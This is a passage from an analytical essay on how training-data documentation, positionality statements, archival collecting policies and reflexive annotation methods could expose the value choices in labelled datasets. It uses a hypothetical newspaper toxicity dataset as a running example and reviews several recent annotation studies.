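The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the timetable allowed enforcement from 2 August 2026. Models on the market before the duty began have until 2 August 2027. Blankvoort and colleagues searched thoroughly and found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. Several major providers had released updated models by then without publishing a summary. Enforcement had not started, so these findings show only how little companies did without the threat of a penalty.

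California's law comes slightly closer to addressing labels. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. Developers must post on their websites a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources, the number of data points and whether it contains personal information. They must also describe the types of data points, which for labelled datasets means the types of labels. Digital Policy Alert's *Generative artificial intelligence* lists the law as in force since 1 January 2026.

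A developer could meet the requirement on labels by writing that its data include toxicity ratings, without saying who gave the ratings, what instructions the raters followed or why it chose that category. Tene, in *California's AB 2013*, reads the law's terms "data" and "datasets" as covering any item used for training. If so, the law presumably covers preference data too, but developers would still not have to report whose preferences they collected.

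### Can a complete form mislead?

Critics of documentation worry that transparency can make a dataset look more neutral than it is. A long list of dates, counts and licences suggests that the makers have disclosed everything relevant, even if it omits every choice that anyone would dispute. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* criticises NeurIPS's policies for mainly producing descriptive metadata. Miceli and colleagues, who did the fieldwork in Buenos Aires and Sofia, want the people documenting a dataset to describe the unequal power between clients and annotators and to question labels such as race and gender.

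Boyd's study offers a little evidence for this worry. One engineer took the existence of the datasheet to mean that "some of the concerns about the data use have obviously been aired". This engineer still read it critically and spent longer on the ethical issues than anyone else, but a busier reader might have felt reassured and stopped there.

Documentation still helps, because outsiders cannot contest choices they cannot see. Hartmann and colleagues could show that Jigsaw's definition of toxicity was stricter than its scheme for annotators only because they could compare the two. The newspaper's datasheet would similarly let an outsider object that readers' reports are a poor way to choose half the comments, since organised groups can report comments they dislike. The outsider could make this objection even if the newspaper had not described the method as a value choice.

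This reply works for choices that appear on the form, but not for the rule on ridicule, which a reader of the newspaper's datasheet would have no reason to suspect. Publishing the annotators' full instructions would reveal the rule with fairly little extra work, because annotators need it in their instructions to apply it. The instructions might still omit the reason for the rule, which dataset makers would then have to supply, perhaps in a statement of their position and interests.

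It is an open question whether bland documentation is worse than none, but a larger version of Boyd's experiment could answer it. One group of engineers would receive a frank datasheet, a second would receive a complete but uninformative one, and a third would receive nothing. If the second group noticed fewer problems than the third, the critics would be right that a form can do harm, and conferences that check only whether a file exists would have good reason to start reading it.

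## Asking dataset makers to examine their own standpoint

The newspaper's editors could write a positionality statement to explain why they count ridicule as toxic. Social scientists often use these short passages to describe their position and how it may have influenced their work. But Scheuerman and colleagues point out that machine learning has no documented culture of reflexivity about values. Other proposals would have the companies that produce data, or annotators, reflect on their standpoint. The most detailed trials, published in 2026, tested reflection by annotators, who have the least power to change a dataset.

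### Two statements for one dataset

The four authors of *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (2024), a paper on the risks of AI in phones and wearable devices, include a positionality statement. They write that they are two men and two women from Southern, Eastern and Central Europe, with diverse ethnic and religious backgrounds, and list their fields of expertise. They add that their positionality may have influenced their choice of method and their analysis, but don't name a choice that it affected. The newspaper could easily write something similar:

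> We are the five editors who made this dataset, three women and two men aged 29 to 58. We have varied religious and political backgrounds and all work in the same city. Our perspectives may have influenced the data.

Nobody could use this to interpret a single label. A more useful statement would be:

> Our project leader moderated comments for nine years and strongly dislikes sarcasm. The mayor's office had also complained to us about ridicule. Our first instructions therefore counted ridicule as toxic. Two of us objected that this would mostly remove criticism of officials. We paid annotators to relabel the comments without the rule, and 1,400 of the 6,000 toxic labels changed. We dropped the rule for remarks about officials and their voters, and we publish both sets of labels. We did not consult the readers whose comments we had labelled toxic.

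A reader can now work out why the pothole comment was labelled toxic in the first version but not in the second. Another newspaper that disagrees with the change can use the original labels. The editors made this possible without revealing anyone's age, religion or gender.

In *Toward Practices for Human-Centered Machine Learning*, Chancellor, who led the study of language in mental-health research, gives a real example that falls between the two. Chancellor has experienced mental illness, though not the illnesses in the research, and writes that this influenced decisions about reporting data, protecting participants' privacy and seeking ethics review. Chancellor names these decisions but does not explain how they would otherwise have been made. Chancellor also argues that defining a model's task means taking a position, for instance when researchers treat people as either ill or well and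 leave out relapse and recovery. On that view, the choice to sort comments into "toxic" and "not toxic" belongs in the newspaper's statement more than the editors' birthplaces do.

Researchers who have tried writing positionality statements have mixed opinions of them. In *Integrating Positionality Statements in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2024), some participants said the statements had helped them consider how their backgrounds affected their studies. Others found the statements hard to fit into their methods or doubted they had much practical relevance.

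### A policy on what to collect

Authors often write a positionality statement after finishing the work, when it may be too late to change the data. Jo and Gebru (2019), in *Lessons from Archives*, propose that dataset makers commit themselves earlier, as archivists do. An archive's mission statement defines what it collects. The Schlesinger Library, for example, documents women's lives. At the Hoover Archives, committees write the mission statement and a more specific collecting policy. Professional curators then decide whether each set of papers fits, and processors may discard individual documents that are private or irrelevant. Archivists also keep records of these decisions.

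Jo and Gebru try the idea on WebText, the 8 million documents that OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-2. OpenAI had collected web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three net upvotes. Jo and Gebru infer that this method was cheap and quick, and that nobody was likely to ask OpenAI to justify using Reddit. They write a mission statement for WebText that gives its origin, its purpose and how little OpenAI intervened in the selection.

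They also write one for a second dataset, meant to collect American English from people who seldom write online. Its collecting policy would target older people, women, and people in rural areas, immigrant neighbourhoods and places with poor internet access. Staff might record oral histories or ask community archives for material.

Jo and Gebru's statement for WebText shows how easily a maker can overlook a choice. In it, they call the dataset "completely non-interventionist" apart from the upvote rule and the removal of Wikipedia articles. But they mention earlier in the paper that OpenAI had also used a blocklist to avoid sexually explicit or offensive parts of Reddit.

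Archives are expensive to run, and Jo and Gebru admit that nobody knows how well their methods would work for much larger datasets. They also concede that selective collecting gives curators a lot of power, but argue that several layers of review spread that power more widely than when one engineer compiles a dataset. That is true if the reviewers differ from one another. Archives mostly kept the papers of governments and elites until the 1960s, so professional curators can share a blind spot for a long time. Huang and Liem describe a partial remedy from museums, which regularly review their collecting policies.

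### Reflection between companies

A mission statement works best when one organisation controls the whole process. In commercial annotation, clients and outsourcing firms each control part of it. Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Computer Vision Datasets*, therefore want reflection to be a joint effort. They drew on the fieldwork in Buenos Aires and Sofia and on 30 interviews, some with engineers at companies that buy labels.

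They take their idea of reflexivity from Bourdieu, who thought that researchers should examine their class, gender and ethnicity, but also the habits they absorb from their discipline and their tendency to imagine that they observe society from outside it. An engineer could write a frank account of their background without mentioning that their field treats ethnicity as a set of mutually exclusive categories, because everyone around them treats it that way too.

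Miceli and colleagues compared six earlier efforts to document datasets, including datasheets. Three topics each appeared in only one of the six: the hierarchy in which people produced the data, how they settled discrepancies, and the reasons for the categories. Miceli and colleagues want clients and annotation firms to record the instructions, the disputes and who had the authority to decide.

The Sofia company's founder considered another client's list of five ethnic groups "very debatable". If they had kept a joint record, the founder could have written down this doubt, and the client would have had to give its reasons or visibly decline to.

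The interviews also suggest why few companies would volunteer for this. An intern in Sofia thought that documentation would become more transparent "if the customer demands it", but had never heard a customer do so. Clients treat many details as confidential. An analyst in Buenos Aires said that when a client buys 80 hours of work, spending 20 of them on documentation is not profitable.

Records can also harm workers. The Buenos Aires company records who was responsible for each mistake, even if someone corrects it before the client notices. If it recorded disputes the same way, managers would have a list of employees who argue. The company could avoid this by recording the objection and the outcome without the annotator's name.

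Outsourcing firms have a selfish reason to record who insisted on a category, because the record would protect them if the client complained about it. The Sofia company already writes down the agreed scope of each project, partly so that clients cannot add requirements later.

Reflection is easier to arrange within a single project. The organisers of World Wide Dishes, a dataset about food from different cultures, kept notes while they built their collection system. Nine of them also wrote structured reflections four months after they finished collecting, according to *The Human Labour of Data Work* (2025). The earlier notes are especially valuable because people may later remember a rushed choice as a considered one.

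### Asking annotators why

Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, asked 30 workers on Prolific, an online platform for paid research, to connect their judgements to their own experience. Participants described their ethnicity, gender and ability, then noted how each had helped or harmed them in everyday life, for example at work.

In the main task, participants rated the fairness of two short advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for a beauty product. They then reread each one and highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair. They labelled these passages with parts of their identity, such as "class" or "native language", and briefly explained each choice. Five participants also gave an hour-long interview.

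Participants drew on different parts of their identity for different texts. One Black woman mentioned her gender when she criticised the job advertisement and her ethnicity when she criticised the beauty product. Several acknowledged that there were things they could not judge, such as what disabled people need. A few changed their minds. One woman had rated the job advertisement "very fair", but on reflection thought its demand for native English speakers could exclude fluent bilingual people.

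The identity labels were less reliable than the explanations. The same woman wrote that luxury products might make people on low incomes feel excluded, but labelled the comment "gender". Anyone who analysed only the labels would have missed her point about class.

Some participants found the exercise upsetting. One became emotional when remembering childhood, and another felt guilty about the advantages of being white. Others wrote almost nothing, including one man whose whole explanation was "Women". Arzberger and colleagues interpret this as withdrawal from a demanding task rather than a misunderstanding, though a bored or hurried worker might write the same.

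The study had no control group, so it cannot show that thinking about identity caused anyone to change their mind. Participants also had to read each text a second time, and that alone may have made someone notice the language requirement. Arzberger and colleagues deliberately filled the texts with cues about fairness, so ordinary material might prompt less reflection.

The task took 32 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour, or about £2.40 for each text. If the newspaper collected five such judgements for each of its 20,000 comments, it would pay about £240,000. Part of that cost comes from the introductory exercises, which would not need repeating, but the method would still be expensive. Arzberger and colleagues suggest reserving it for difficult or high-stakes material.

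### AXLE

Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, used a control group. Their method, AXLE, has annotators reflect before they label anything. They read a short story about a public dispute, such as a town meeting over housing for migrants. They then answered up to five questions from a language model about their own experience, and the model turned their answers into a first-person account of at least 120 words. They could reread this account while they labelled.

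Each of the 104 participants rated ten short posts from "not harmful" to "clearly harmful" and explained every rating. The posts came from a set of 30 synthetic posts about immigration, religion or gender. Munir and colleagues chose posts without slurs that people with relevant experience might interpret differently from others. One post reads, "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable." The control group rated the same posts without the story, conversation or personal account.

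| Measure | With AXLE (60 people) | Control (44 people) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average harm rating, 1 to 5 | 3.12 | 2.78 | 0.029 |
| Relevance of own identity or experience, 1 to 5 | 3.35 | 2.94 | 0.041 |
| Spread of labels, in bits | 2.05 | 1.88 | 0.011 |
| Median session, in minutes | 51.4 | 43.8 | 0.010 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if AXLE had no effect. The spread of labels is their entropy,

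H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of people who chose label i. It is 0 if everyone chooses the same label and about 2.32 if the five labels are equally common. The control group's 1.88 bits is the spread of about 3.7 equally common labels, and AXLE raised this to about 4.1. Participants already disagreed a great deal, and AXLE made them disagree somewhat more.

Some of the increase could come from unequal group sizes, because entropy tends to look lower when fewer people label an item. For the ten immigration posts, 36 people used AXLE and 20 did not. By a standard approximation, this would create a false difference of about 0.06 bits on those posts. The groups for the other 20 posts were equal in size, so the effect on the overall average is only about 0.02 of the 0.17-bit increase.

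A more serious problem is that the same people rated all ten posts on a subject. The test treated the 30 posts as independent evidence, but for religion and for gender each group had only 12 people, so two or three unusual raters could increase the spread on ten posts at once. AXLE also had no consistent effect on a separate measure of agreement, which fell for religion and gender but rose slightly for immigration.

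Munir and colleagues call the study preliminary and warn that the sample was small and the posts deliberately difficult, so the effects are probably larger than they would be on ordinary data. More than half of the participants were in the immigration part, which also served as a pilot while the team was still adjusting AXLE. The team did not correct its secondary tests for the number it ran. The simplest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. For the two main measures, the harm and relevance ratings, the threshold would be 0.025, and neither result would meet it. With the three secondary measures included, it would be 0.01, which the entropy result just misses.

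The language model's role is another concern. When Munir and colleagues checked 12 of the personal accounts against the conversations, five contained something the participant's answers did not support. These errors alone could increase disagreement, because rereading different, partly invented stories about themselves may push people in different directions. A better control group would have a conversation of the same length about something irrelevant, such as cooking, and receive an account of that. The comparison would also show how much of the effect came from talking to a model first.

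The participants' explanations are some evidence that AXLE does more than add noise. In a subsample of 24 people, half of the explanations with AXLE appealed to personal experience, group membership or familiar patterns of speech, compared with a fifth in the control group. People were just as likely to commit to one interpretation with AXLE as without it.

### Changing the categories

Participants in both trials could explain or change their answers, but they could not change the question. Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Data Work*, gave annotators more say. For a dataset of good and bad reporting practices, they ran workshops on news coverage of feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender. Seventy-nine activists, journalists and researchers from 35 countries took part.

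The organisers began with a draft list of categories and invited participants to criticise it. Fifty people attended the first workshop, held in English, Spanish and Portuguese in December 2024. They labelled articles in small groups and discussed them. Participants proposed a category for passive sentences that excuse the killer, which are common in Spanish-language news. They also pointed out that photographs can frame a story, so the organisers extended the task to images. One group found six problems that the organisers had missed when they labelled the same article as a demonstration.

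A single list for all three languages was difficult to make. The organisers had given "passionate outburst" as an example of sensational language, but its translation, "crimen pasional", is a phrase people have historically used to excuse such killings. Participants also disagreed about whether reports should give the exact location of a crime.

The organisers therefore held separate Spanish and English workshops in 2025, with 31 and 14 participants. They aimed for "tactical consensus", their term for a negotiated agreement that is good enough for a particular dataset and setting. This worked fairly well among the Spanish speakers, who mostly came from Latin America. The English speakers came from places as different as Nepal and Kenya, and found it harder to agree on categories.

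Participants received $60 for the later workshops, or $100 if they led a group, but nothing for the first. The 28 who continued labelling on their own received at least $40 more. The organisers set these amounts without consulting participants, partly because budgets and payment systems left little room for negotiation. They also had to set up group chats and weekly meetings to help with the distress of reading about murders.

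These workshops are the best evidence here that reflection can alter a dataset's categories. But the participants already shared feminist commitments, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. The newspaper would have to bring together the mayor's supporters and critics, along with people who receive abuse, and they might not reach even a tactical consensus. The workshops also had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether an ordinary email consultation would have produced the same changes.

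### Objections and replies

Authors may put themselves at risk by disclosing who they are. Someone who reveals that they are gay or have a mental illness could face harassment or lose a job, and people with the most unusual perspectives may risk the most. Annotators face a similar risk. Arzberger and colleagues warn that someone could identify an annotator by combining several harmless-looking details. The newspaper's second statement shows that authors can often explain a decision through their work and interests alone. When a decision depends on something private, authors should be free to leave that detail out.

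Critics also complain that statements become a ritual. The sociologist Savolainen (2023) read some of them and concluded that their real purpose is to signal loyalty to "social justice" ideology and to particular identity groups. Other critics, from almost the opposite political direction, object that privileged researchers can use a confession to relieve their guilt and restore their authority. Chancellor replies that the point is to examine one's choices, not to signal virtue or punish oneself.

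This is a fair defence of Chancellor's own statement, but hardly of a list of nationalities. Even guided reflection can become routine. Two of the 12 people who used it in the AXLE subsample ended all ten of their explanations with the same sentence. Journals could discourage this by asking authors to name a decision they changed, though some authors would probably learn to supply a trivial one.

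*Positionality and Its Problems*, a paper in a psychology journal, makes the deeper objection that authors cannot give a credible account of their own position because they write from within it. It also argues that science can reduce bias without statements of position. The first argument is right about blind spots, since editors who all dislike sarcasm may never think to mention it. But readers can check whether 1,400 labels changed without trusting the editors' self-knowledge. The second argument holds where others can repeat the work and compare results, but repeating the newspaper's labelling with the same instructions would only reproduce its rule on ridicule.

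Some defenders of positionality statements want them in every kind of research. Wonkhe's *positionality statements are relevant for all research* argues that they can matter especially in quantitative work, where an assumption of neutrality can hide the researcher's role. The abstract of *Positionality statements in science* claims only that they can be useful in many fields "when they are used knowingly". I find this narrower claim more convincing, because a statement that doesn't identify any decision gives readers little to use in any field.

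Readers may also mistake identity for viewpoint. In the earlier experiments, demographic groups predicted individual labels poorly, and these trials illustrate why. One Black woman in Arzberger and colleagues' study objected that the beauty advertisement treated darker skin as inferior. Another wrote that its promise of "flawless fairness" made her feel good because she was unhappy with her skin. A reader who knew only that both were Black women could not have told which of them had objected. Reflexive prompts have an advantage over demographic forms here because they let people explain what mattered to them.

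Finally, more reflection does not necessarily produce better labels. Munir and colleagues welcome the extra disagreement because they want to record how different people interpret a post, but they accept that it would count as a failure if annotators were supposed to apply a shared rule. Even in a survey of opinion, a wider spread of answers is an improvement only if it is closer to the spread among the people the survey is meant to represent, and AXLE's trial had no such benchmark.

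### What a convincing trial would measure

A better trial would recruit teams that have drafted a dataset's categories and instructions but have not collected labels. A random half of the teams would examine their own interests and assumptions with a facilitator. The other half would spend the same time with a facilitator checking their instructions for clarity, since any careful second look might improve them. Every team would submit its plans before and after these sessions.

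The main result would be what the teams changed, such as a category they dropped, an instruction they rewrote or a group of annotators they no longer excluded. How thoughtful a team's statement sounded would not count. Annotators could label the same sample of items under the old and new versions to show whether the changes affected many labels.

Changes can also make a dataset worse, so the people it affects would have to judge them. For the newspaper, the judges would include readers whose comments the software might remove, people who receive abuse, and the annotators. They would compare each team's two versions without knowing which came first or what kind of session the team had attended. The researchers should report each group's verdict separately, because an average could hide that a change helped one group and harmed another.

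If 20% of teams would change a category without reflection and 50% would with it, the trial would need about 40 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most researchers could not recruit that many alone, but a funder or a large conference could, and it could make taking part a condition of support.
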